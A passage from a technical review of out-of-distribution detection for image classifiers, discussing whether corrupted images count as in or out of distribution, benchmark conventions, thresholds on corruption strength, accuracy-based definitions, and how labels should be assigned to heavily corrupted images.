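One detector separated doodles of known classes from photographs almost perfectly, with a score of 96.9, and did worse than the simple baseline on photographs of new classes. The 96.9 is a success if doodles of known classes count as out of distribution, but a developer who wants the classifier to handle drawings would call it a failure.

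*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) adds practical reasons for rejecting corrupted images. Flagging such an image may be easier than classifying it correctly. Many detectors can also be added to a trained classifier without changing its accuracy on ordinary images, whereas training for robustness may reduce that accuracy, though researchers dispute this. In some applications, the user is looking for the altered appearance itself. For example, a system that inspects identical parts on a production line should flag a scratched one.

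In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that detectors should accept corrupted images of familiar classes. They say the main goal of machine learning is to generalize beyond the training distribution, and a test that rewards detectors for rejecting every unfamiliar-looking image works against that goal. In one of their benchmarks, a classifier is trained to identify COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single image bank. X-rays from other hospitals look different, but the classifier would be of little use there if its detector rejected them. For the same reason, they count CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, as ID. They count CIFAR-100-C as OOD because its classes are new to a CIFAR-10 network. However, accepting an image does little good if the classifier then mislabels it, so some researchers instead draw the boundary by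 whether the classifier labels the image correctly.

Counting corrupted images as in or out of distribution can change a detector's measured performance considerably. In an invented example, a detector with a fixed score threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 clean images, 600 of 1,000 corrupted images of known classes, and 100 of 1,000 images from new classes.

| Treatment of corrupted images | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted by mistake |
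|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Reject | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 700 of 2,000 (35%) |
| Accept | 1,550 of 2,000 (77.5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The detector's false acceptance rate stays at 10% if corrupted images count as ID but rises to 35% if they count as OOD, even though its decisions are the same. If they count as ID, however, the detector rejects more than a fifth of the images it should accept. Its operator would have to lower the score threshold to accept 95% of ID images again, so FPR95 would probably be above 10%.

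### What detectors respond to

Yang, Zhou and Liu found that counting more kinds of images as ID can greatly lower a detector's AUROC. They trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used images of letters as OOD. An energy-based detector, whose score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, reached an AUROC of 99.7% when only MNIST test images counted as ID. The AUROC fell to 25.5% when they also counted digits from another handwriting collection and the house numbers of SVHN as ID. At that level, the detector usually scored a letter as more typical of the ID set than a digit. The test was severe because the added images made up 78% of the ID set and house numbers look very different from MNIST digits.

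They also built a score using only the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer outputs, which reflect style more than objects. When MNIST was the only ID dataset, this score separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.8%. A detector can therefore do very well on a test of new classes without recognizing anything about them.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to remove this shortcut. The usual ImageNet training set, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and is part of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000. The researchers took new classes from ImageNet-21K so that both groups of images went through the same collection process. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROC for four of the detectors. In each column the ID images come first. OpenImage-O is a set of photographs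 from outside ImageNet that show new classes.

| Detector | Clean vs OpenImage-O | Clean vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 46.4 |
| ASH-B (drops most feature values) | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 41.8 |
| ViM (combines features and logits) | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 31.8 |
| KNN (distance to training images) | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 26.3 |

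ASH-B beats the 2016 baseline by 5.5 points on the outside photographs but does not beat it on ImageNet-OOD, so its advantage probably comes from differences between the sources. No detector beats the baseline by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, KNN scores a photograph of a new class as more familiar than a sketch of a known class about three times in four.

In another test, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images with lower ViM scores than the photograph fell from over 99% to 61.6%. They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Because these networks have no training data, no images are ID for them. The detectors still tended to flag severely blurred photographs as OOD and accept very noisy ones, but they performed at chance level on ImageNet-OOD images.

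### Known classes in OOD test sets

The accept-all and leave-out conventions both assume that the OOD images show new classes, but often they don't. ImageNet-O, an older OOD set, includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class, so a detector that sensibly accepts such a picture is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a set of scene photographs because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

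Comparing class names catches only some of these cases. ImageNet-1K includes "violin" but not "viola", and people can hardly tell the two apart unless they see them side by side. Nearly all pictures labeled "aqualung" show a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Building ImageNet-OOD took 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and another six of removing doubtful images.

Conversely, images used as ID can show unknown classes. Researchers routinely use the ImageNet validation set as ID, but a project that relabelled all 50,000 of its images found 2,597 (about 5%) that fit none of the 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses these images as the starting point for an OOD test set because they come from the same source as the training data, whereas OOD images from elsewhere may also differ in appearance.

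### Sketches, toys and subspecies

Even with perfect labels, it can be unclear whether an image shows a known class with a changed appearance or a new class. A sketch of a dog belongs to the class "dog" if that class includes pictures of dogs in any medium. This definition suits a program that organises a picture library, but a car should not brake for a drawing of a pedestrian on a poster. Toys are even harder to sort. ImageNet-1K has a class for teddy bears, so a toy bear does not count as a bear with an unusual appearance. But the dataset has no class for toy elephants, so a toy elephant could be either an elephant with a changed appearance or an object of an unknown class.

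Whether an image counts as out of distribution can also depend on how broadly the classes are interpreted. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, so an image of one is a semantic shift. But the network may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an animal that looks different from those in the training data.

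In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that some benchmarks treat the label "African bush elephant" as new although "African elephant" is a training class. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand and nobody can name the grain at which it stops being a heap. They respond by measuring how far each image has shifted instead of declaring it in or out of distribution.

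They measured both shifts with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same feature space. They wrote captions that varied either the object or the style, and used them to find a rotation of the space that puts object information in one half of the coordinates and style information in the other. An image's semantic shift is its distance from nearby ImageNet-1K images in the object half, and its covariate shift is the corresponding distance in the style half. They divided each distance into eight levels, which sorted the 11.6 million images of ImageNet-21K into 64 groups.

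Most of the eight detectors tested gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the lowest and highest levels of semantic shift. The level of covariate shift made much less difference. KNN, for instance, gained 6.6 points per semantic level and lost 2.2 per covariate level. ImageNet-21K consists largely of ordinary photographs, so even its upper covariate levels are mild compared with a set of sketches, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those from ImageNet-OOD. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass, a detector based on distances to class averages gained 2.9 points per covariate level and 2.7 per semantic level. Strong changes of style therefore seem to affect at least some detectors about as much as changes of class do.

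The grading relies on CLIP and separates semantic from covariate shift imperfectly. The style half alone was still enough to identify the correct class out of 1,000 for 7% of ImageNet-1K test images, compared with 0.1% by chance. The two shifts also tend to occur together in real photographs. Of about 856,000 images at the highest semantic level, only 898 were at the lowest covariate level, and no image combined the lowest semantic level with the highest covariate level. Even with a graded scale, operators still have to decide at which level to start rejecting images.

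### Current practice

In BROAD, a benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, corrupted images count as out of distribution. A detector should reject every image in its twelve datasets, which cover new classes, adversarial perturbations, computer-generated images, corruptions, and photographs that show two known classes at once. The corrupted images include ImageNet-C photographs with blur, noise, snow or brightening at severity 5. The photographs with two classes fit neither definition of shift well. If a dog sits next to a cat, both classes are known, but a classifier that must give one label has no fully correct answer.

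No detector did well on every test. With a vision transformer, the detector ViM reached 95.8% AUROC on new classes, 79.8% on corruptions and 56.9% on adversarial images. A detector that averages feature distances over all layers reached 95.6% on corruptions but 26.1% on photographs with two classes. With ResNet-50, an older network, the maximum softmax probability detected corrupted images much better (86.7%) than new classes (67.3%).

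Papers from 2025 and 2026 still follow different conventions. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD, which adds ImageNet-C to the in-distribution test images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses shifted images from OpenOOD and BROAD and argues that detectors should flag them because the network may be unreliable on them. *TASTE* (2026) also tests detection on CIFAR-10-C, alongside datasets of new classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests whether a detector can separate known classes from new ones when images of both are corrupted at severity 5.

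Papers also use different terms for these images. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues) calls both shifted images of known classes and images of unseen classes OOD. *ODP-Bench* (2025) lists ImageNet-C among its 29 "OOD datasets", but its task is to predict how well a classifier will perform on them, which doesn't require rejecting any images. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses both "covariate-shifted ID" and "closed-set OOD" for altered images of the same 314 known classes.

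The full-spectrum test of OpenOOD v1.5 includes 10,000 corrupted photographs, drawn evenly from 15 types of corruption at all five severities, and counts them all as ID. A photograph with defocus blur at severity 5 is therefore ID in OpenOOD, but it is OOD in BROAD. The two benchmarks don't conflict at severity 1, because BROAD contains no mild corruptions.

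## Where to set a threshold on corruption strength

Guérin and colleagues tested a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, on brightened CIFAR-10 test images. Brightening programs usually multiply every pixel value by a factor and cap the results at 255, so a larger factor turns more of the picture white. The network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, compared with 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

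Anyone who wants to call the brightest images OOD has to choose a threshold factor beyond which images count as OOD. There is no obvious choice based on the four accuracies. At factor 2 the network makes three times as many errors as before, but it is still right four times out of five. There is no obvious choice based on individual images either. In the examples that Guérin and colleagues print, the network still classifies a cat correctly at factor 4 and misclassifies a frog before any brightening.

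### The argument by small steps

Suppose somebody raises the brightness factor from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.01. In one step, no pixel value changes by more than 3 of its 255 levels, and a viewer can't tell neighbouring images apart. The following argument then seems to show that even the brightest image is ID:

1. The original photograph is ID.
2. If an image is ID, it is still ID after a change too small to notice.
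3. Therefore, after 300 such changes, the image at factor 4 is ID.

Someone who is sure that the image at factor 4 is OOD can also run the argument backwards through the same 300 images and conclude that the original is OOD. This is the sorites paradox applied to brightness. Long and colleagues found the same paradox in the names of classes.

The second premise is attractive because being ID seems to depend on how an image looks, but a classifier can react to changes that people would ignore. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next. When the photograph changed in scale, a ResNet-18 switched its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. If "ID" meant "correctly labelled", one tiny change could move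 an image out of distribution and a later one could move it back in.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use a mild form of the small-steps argument. They reason that because each change is small, their sequences don't take an image "far out-of-distribution". That is plausible for 30 gentle steps, but the same reasoning would also apply to all 300 steps of the brightness example. If the network's loss of accuracy were spread evenly over those steps, it would misclassify only about 19 more of the 10,000 test images at each step.

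### A fixed cut, degrees or a borderline band

One reply is to reject the second premise at a single step and admit that the choice of step is a convention. Driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49, but a speed limit of 50 is still useful because everyone can follow the same rule. Benchmarks also set thresholds by convention. In their experiments, Guérin and colleagues treat images as OOD at a brightness factor of 3, a blur radius of 2 and a pixelization ratio of 0.5, without deriving these values from anything.

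A brightness threshold needs a purpose, because without one there is no reason to prefer 3 to 2.5. Any threshold also produces pointless errors near the boundary. If it is set at 2.5, a detector is right to accept an image at 2.49 and wrong to accept an almost identical one at 2.51. Benchmark makers can avoid this by comparing clean images only with heavily corrupted ones, as BROAD does, but then the benchmark doesn't test the images in between.

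Another reply is that images can be OOD to a degree. If the original is OOD to degree 0 and the image at factor 4 is OOD to degree 1, each step might add 1/300. The second premise is then almost true of every step, and the small errors add up.

Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) built a training method on this idea in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*. They first trained several networks on CIFAR-100. One was trained only on clean images. Another was also trained on corrupted images with their original labels, which treats them as in distribution (ID). A third was trained to assign equal probability to every class when given a corrupted image, which treats such images as out of distribution (OOD). The corruptions covered 15 types at five levels of strength.

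Both networks trained with corrupted images became better at detecting images from other datasets but less accurate on CIFAR-100. For the network that treated corrupted images as OOD, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. Techapanurak and colleagues concluded that mildly corrupted images behave as ID images, because their content is intact and training the network to have low confidence in classifying them impairs what it has learned. They attributed the other network's drop in accuracy to severe corruptions, which had destroyed the content that the labels described.

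The conclusion is plausible, but the fall in accuracy is weak evidence for it. The paper also includes a network trained to give every class an equal share on photographs from a separate web collection instead of on corrupted images. Its accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 79.3% to 76.6%, so the loss may come from this kind of training rather than from the mild corruptions.

Techapanurak and colleagues then gave each corruption a degree. They measured the accuracy aᵢ of a clean-trained network on every combination of type and level, and trained a new network with these target shares for K classes:

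correct class: aᵢ  each other class: (1 − aᵢ) / (K − 1)

With the accuracies from the brightness example, an image at factor 2 would have a target of 80.4% for its correct class and 2.2% for each of the other nine. At factor 4, the targets would be 37.9% and 6.9%. The network trained this way kept its accuracy on CIFAR-100. With a score threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it rejected 86.0% of images from other datasets, compared with 25.2% for a standard network. Networks trained with only one type of corruption rejected between 25.9% and 77.9%, depending on the type.

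These results show that degrees are useful in training. But all images with the same type and level of corruption get the same degree, even if the dog is still obvious in one photograph and has vanished in another. As with the grades of Long and colleagues, a monitor also still has to accept or reject each image.

A borderline band postpones that decision. For example, images up to factor 1.5 could count as ID, images from factor 3 as OOD, and those in between as undecided. Guérin and colleagues describe a similar approach in a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which contains only images that two people independently labelled as OOD. This removes disputed cases from the test without settling them. The small-steps argument also applies to the edges of the band, since a change from 1.50 to 1.51 would turn a clear case into an undecided one. In use, a monitor could send undecided images to a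 person, if one is available in time.

All three replies are coherent, but none gives a specific threshold. To set one, researchers have to tie it to something they can measure.

### Severity levels

The simplest rule places the threshold on a setting of the corruption program, such as a blur radius. A blur radius can't be compared with a brightness factor, so researchers often use the five severity levels of ImageNet-C instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who introduced ImageNet-C, describe the levels as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing" but give no formula for setting them, and nothing in the design ensures that level 3 blur is as strong as level 3 noise.

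Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that the types of corruption differ in difficulty. Fog, for instance, often hides an object's class more than brightening does. To compensate, they add up a network's error rates E over the five levels of a corruption c and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = (E₁,c + … + E₅,c) / (E₁,c + … + E₅,c for AlexNet)

A ResNet-50's error is 57% of AlexNet's on brightness and 89% on frosted-glass blur. Dividing by AlexNet's error makes it easier to compare networks across corruptions, but it doesn't change the severity levels. Corruption also varies within a level. Each fog cloud is different, and the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage.

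Even two kinds of noise reach the same difficulty at different levels. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's performance dropped visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian noise, but only starting at level 4 for shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) calibrated corruption levels with two standard measures of how much an altered image differs from the original. They tested ten corruptions on three classifiers that all use CLIP features. Each classifier was at least 70% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, but at level 5 accuracy fell to 5–9% with Gaussian noise and 47–54% with patch masking, which covers parts of the image. The order of difficulty also depended on the task. Patch masking was the mildest corruption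 for all three classifiers on ImageNet, but on a dataset of bird species, fog was mildest for one classifier and a patterned loss of pixels was mildest for the other two.

A rule that "level 5 is OOD" would group images that a classifier gets right half the time with images that it nearly always gets wrong. Benchmark makers can instead tune the levels by accuracy, as Li, Klein and colleagues did for LAION-C. They chose the lower levels so that accuracy would decline gradually towards chance. But a level then stands for the accuracy of particular people or models, so it would be simpler to use accuracy directly.

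### Tests on a batch of images

A statistical test can compare a batch of new images with a batch of ID images. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the version that did best overall, a classifier first turns each image into its ten softmax shares. For each class, the test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two batches:

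Z = max over z of |F_ID(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the fraction of images in the batch whose share for that class is at most z. Each of the ten comparisons could give a false alarm, so the test detects a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

The table shows how often this test reported a shift, averaged over experiments that altered different proportions of the images.

| Alteration | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
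|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 10 | 0% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 100 | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, displacement and zoom | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |

The test never detected a shift with ten slightly rotated images but nearly always did with 10,000, even though the images were altered in the same way in every column.

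If both batches contain m images, the gap Z must exceed about 1.73·√(2/m) to give a p-value below 0.005. The required gap is 0.24 for batches of 100 images, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. If an alteration moves one of the curves by 0.05, the test will usually miss it with batches of 1,000 and detect it with batches of 10,000.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves a related result for tests that examine images as they arrive. The method reduces each image to one number, ranks it among a fixed set of reference images and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It raises an alarm once the bets have multiplied the starting capital by, say, 20, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. It is guaranteed to detect a shift of size Δ, as measured by the ranks, after a number of images proportional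 to 1/Δ², apart from a logarithmic factor. Detecting a shift half as large therefore requires roughly four times as many images.

A larger batch makes the test better at detecting whether two distributions differ. But any brightness factor other than 1 changes the distribution, so a perfect test would detect a shift even at a factor of 1.01. It would also detect one in some ordinary test sets. Rabanser and colleagues found that the handwritten sixes in the MNIST training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the significance threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for that comparison, although the difference did not harm the classifier. If statistical significance made images OOD, the MNIST test set would be OOD for networks trained on MNIST.

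Rabanser and colleagues note that these tests also don't apply to single images. The result describes the whole batch, so the same brightened photograph could belong to one batch that passes and another that fails.

### Detector scores

Because a detector judges single images, one could set its score threshold to accept 95% of clean images, increase the brightness until the detector rejects half of the images, and use that brightness factor as the strength threshold. This strength threshold would depend on the detector and the network. It would also be useless for evaluating that detector, because the detector's own decisions would have determined which images count as out of distribution.

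This rule assumes that stronger corruption makes images look less familiar to a detector, which isn't always true. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) applied 22 kinds of corruption to images from outside CIFAR-10. They expected the corruption to make these images easier to reject, since a clean training set contains nothing like them. A detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class wrongly accepted 10.8% of uncorrupted images from VOC12 and 7.3% from ImageNet. Blur and geometric distortions raised these rates about fivefold, but modestly lowered the error rate for handwritten digits and for a set of internet photographs.

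The experiment shows that a detector's score can move in the wrong direction as corruption is added, so a threshold based on that score might exclude mildly blurred images but accept badly blurred ones. It doesn't show that a detector will accept a blurred photograph of a known class, because the images were foreign to the classifier from the start.

A heavily corrupted known object can also score as more out of distribution than a lightly corrupted new one. The detector in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* separated known from new classes almost perfectly at most combinations of severity. But when the known classes were at severity 5 and the new ones at severity 1 or 3, its AUROC was below 0.4%, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of known and new images in the wrong order. The paper describes this combination as unlikely in practice because images from one camera usually share conditions.

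Some detectors are meant to measure only image quality. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) aims to identify departures from normal operating conditions, and explicitly not to predict whether a particular output is correct. This is a clear goal for an operator who wants to know when a lens is dirty, but the operator must still decide how much dirt is too much.

### An accuracy floor

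Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous definition: a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a value that the user has chosen. Applied to the brightness example, it gives these results:

| Accuracy floor | Original (93.7%) | Factor 2 (80.4%) | Factor 3 (55.2%) | Factor 4 (37.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| 75% | ID | ID | OOD | OOD |
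| 50% | ID | ID | ID | OOD |

If accuracy falls linearly between the measured points, a 90% floor corresponds to a brightness factor of about 1.3 and a 75% floor to about 2.2. The same floor also works for blur or noise, so it puts different corruptions on a common scale, unlike severity levels.

The floor is still a convention, but the application can supply a reason for it. Suppose that rejecting an image costs R and acting on a wrong label costs E. If accuracy is a, accepting the images costs (1 − a)·E per image on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than rejecting when

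a > 1 − R/E

The minimum accuracy should be 75% if an error is four times as bad as a rejection, and 90% if it is ten times as bad. The same brightened images could therefore reasonably count as in distribution for a photo library and out of distribution for a car.

A single accuracy floor doesn't suit every classifier, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an accuracy of 76.1% for a ResNet-50 and 56.5% for AlexNet on clean ImageNet photographs, so a 90% floor would make even those images OOD for both. One solution is to limit the drop from clean accuracy instead. At brightness factor 2, the ResNet-34 had lost 13.3 points, so those images are ID if the allowed drop is 15 points and OOD if it is 10.

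The more serious limitation is that accuracy describes a set of images, not each image in it. If 70% of the images in a set are originals and 30% have a brightness factor of 4, the network's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 93.7 + 0.3 × 37.9 = 77.0%. That is above a 75% floor, so the whole set counts as ID, including the very bright images. If half the images are brightened, accuracy is 65.8% and the whole set counts as OOD, including the originals. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't apply to individual images. They say it could help an operator notice a decline in performance over time, which is a different task from deciding whether to trust the network's label for one image.

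### Harmful and harmless shift

The accuracy rule separates changes that damage a classifier's performance from changes that don't, but even a harmless change can be easy to detect. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, training on half of the viewing angles and testing on the other half. Their test clearly detected the change of angle, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. Outside image classification, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four collections of tabular data, such as bank and hospital records, on which accuracy fell by less than the paper's limit of 4.84 percentage points. Five standard detectors still distinguished the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticizes statistical tests for shift as "too sensitive" because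 they ignore performance.

Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which an operator rarely has for new images. Rabanser and colleagues proposed labelling only a few. They trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked the original classifier's labels on the images that the second classifier most confidently called new. This required correct labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because the method selects the most unusual images, it is better suited to finding harm than to estimating average accuracy.

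More recent methods try to do without new labels. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, call a classifier suitable for a set of user images if

accuracy on user images ≥ accuracy on test images − m

where m is the largest acceptable drop. They estimate the chance that each label is correct from signals such as the maximum softmax probability, using a formula fitted to labelled images from the original source. They then average these chances over each set and compare the averages.

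The filter starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than m. It declares the classifier "suitable" if there is strong evidence against this, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". A small batch tends to be inconclusive because it provides too little evidence that the classifier is safe, whereas an ordinary test for shift tends to pass a small batch because there is too little evidence of change. For a monitor, an inconclusive result is the more cautious error. On satellite images from different years and regions, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%.

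*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement instead of confidence. Its method, D3M, draws many alternative versions of a network's last layer, all plausible given the training data. It measures how often each version disagrees with the original network on a batch of images and keeps the highest rate. After repeating this on many ID batches, it raises an alarm when a new batch's highest rate is above, say, 95% of the earlier ones. The reasoning is that the original network is more likely to get an image wrong when equally plausible networks disagree on it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method detects harmful shifts and tends to ignore harmless ones if the shift and the true labels meet certain assumptions.

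Nguyen and colleagues include CIFAR-10.1 among their test cases. It is a later collection of uncorrupted photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The photographs differ from the original test set only through subtle changes in how researchers collected them, but Nguyen and colleagues treat them as a harmful shift that a monitor should flag. So a rule based on accuracy can count ordinary photographs as out of distribution, as well as brightened ones as in distribution.

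Other methods allow some change before raising an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shift as it runs and reacts quickly to harmful shift. Another, by Amoukou and colleagues, trains a separate model to estimate the classifier's errors.

All of these methods must infer accuracy indirectly, and heavy corruption can make the inference unreliable. Pouget and colleagues say that without assumptions about how the new images differ, nobody can guarantee that the estimated probabilities of a correct prediction will match the real ones. If a network is confidently wrong about overexposed photographs, its estimated accuracy will be too high, and the filter may classify the network as suitable for them.

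## When a corrupted image loses its label

Guérin and colleagues label one CIFAR-10 photograph "dog" at every brightness, but they ask whether the brightest version is still a dog. That version multiplies pixel values by 4, so every value of 64 or more becomes 255, the maximum. This removes all differences within the upper three quarters of the scale, so a pale dog can merge with a pale background.

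The network's accuracy at this factor is 37.9% if every photograph keeps its class. Suppose a network gives 38 of 100 brightened photographs their original class, but people can recognize nothing in 30 of the 100, including 3 of the 38. If every photograph keeps its class, the accuracy is 38%. If the 30 have no class, any label the network gives them is wrong, and the accuracy is 35%. If a tester leaves the 30 out, the network is right about 35 of 70, or 50%.

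### Four rules for the true class

There are at least four ways to decide the true class of an altered image:

- Under the source rule, the image keeps the class of the photograph it came from. Hendrycks and Dietterich labelled ImageNet-C this way.
- Under the perception rule, the image has the class that people see in it now, or none if they see none. The human judges of Tramèr and colleagues applied this rule to altered digits.
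- Under the inference rule, the image has the class that the best possible observer would infer from its pixels. This observer knows exactly how often each photograph occurs and how the corruption works.
- Under the purpose rule, the image has the class that the application needs it to have, or none if the application can't use it.

The rules agree on a clear photograph of a dog, but not on harder cases.

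| Image | Source rule | Perception rule | Inference rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph turned fully black | Dog | None | No class stands out | None, though a car should treat its camera as blind |
| Blurred dog, recognizable only from its lead | Dog | Dog, if viewers notice the lead | Very probably dog | Dog for a photo library, none for a program that identifies breeds |
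| Noisy dog that a trained network recognizes but people don't | Dog | None | Dog | Dog, unless a person must be able to check the answer |

Under the source rule, a black file made from a photograph of a dog and an identical file made from a photograph of a ship have different classes. Guérin and colleagues define their label oracle as a function Ω, which gives each image x a single answer Ω(x). No such function can follow the source rule here, because the answer depends on which photograph the file was made from.

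The blurred dog reveals a problem with the inference rule. The best observer uses every pixel, and if nearly all photographs with leads are dog photographs, the lead is strong evidence of a dog. By the same reasoning, the observer would still answer "dog" if the picture were cropped so that only the lead was left, although the picture would contain no dog. The inference rule therefore recovers the label that the original photograph probably had, which isn't always what the altered picture shows.

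The noisy dog is a realistic case. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs, and these networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on. The images must therefore have contained information that people didn't use, as the fine-tuning experiment with LAION-C also suggests. A network's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is gone. One of Geirhos and colleagues' networks, trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

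The purpose rule avoids these puzzles by basing the label on what a system should do with the image. Operators often want to know this, but the rule means that the same file can have a class in a photo library and none in a car. The many people who share a benchmark can't use the rule until they agree on an application.

### Copied labels and P(Y | X)

Makers of corruption benchmarks often say that their changes preserve the label, and express this as P(Y | X) staying the same. Li, Klein and colleagues say this of LAION-C, though they tuned its strongest distortions until people or a mid-sized model could only guess. The two statements are compatible because whether a distortion preserves an image's label is a separate question from whether people or a model can still recognize the image.

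The training distribution has no P(y | x) for images that it never produces, so there is nothing for the corrupted distribution to leave unchanged. Copying the labels creates a new conditional probability instead. If a corruption T always turns a given photograph x into the same altered image T(x), the new probability is

P_te(y | x′) = Σ P_tr(x, y) / Σ P_tr(x)

where both sums run over all photographs x that T turns into x′. In words, it is the share of class y among the originals that could have become x′.

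How a corrupted image's class probabilities relate to those of the original photographs depends on the corruption. Swapping light and dark is reversible, so each negative comes from exactly one photograph and has the same class probabilities. Turning photographs completely black makes them all the same image. In CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, that black image has a 10% probability of belonging to each class, even though each original clearly showed one thing. The label copied from each original is still correct under the source rule, but the black pixels contain no information about it.

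An altered image can also match an ordinary one exactly. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with noise until it looks like an 8. If an ordinary 8 had exactly the same pixels, P_tr(8 | x) would be close to 1, but the label copied from the original image would still be 5. P(Y | X) would then be defined at x and would have changed.

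If every image is given a tiny nonzero probability, as in the Gaussian model of sensor noise, P_tr(y | x) is defined even for the black image. But it is then highest for the class with the darkest photographs. If that class were ships, the definition would make "ship" the correct label for a blackened photograph of a dog.

"Label-preserving" makes more sense as a description of the scene than of the photograph. A dog is still a dog in fog, and it is still a dog when a program draws fog over its photograph. Since this is true however thick the fog is, we can't use it to decide when the photograph no longer shows a dog.

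### How the evidence for a class fades

The inference rule allows an exact calculation in a simple case. Suppose an image is a single measurement, +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and dogs and cats are equally common. A corruption adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best observer answers "dog" when the result is positive and "cat" when it is negative, because positive values are more likely to come from +1.

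This observer gets a dog wrong only when the noise is below −1. In units of the standard deviation, the noise must be below −1/σ, so the best possible accuracy is

Φ(1/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Cats give the same result by symmetry. For a single image with measurement x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from a dog:

P(dog | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²))

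| Noise σ | Best possible accuracy | P(dog) for an image at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 53.1% |

No network could beat these accuracies. At σ = 4, even the best possible network would make about 40 mistakes per 100 images by the source rule, though each would be the most reasonable answer given the pixels. A tester who used copied labels would blame the network for these mistakes, even though the noise caused them by destroying information about the original label.

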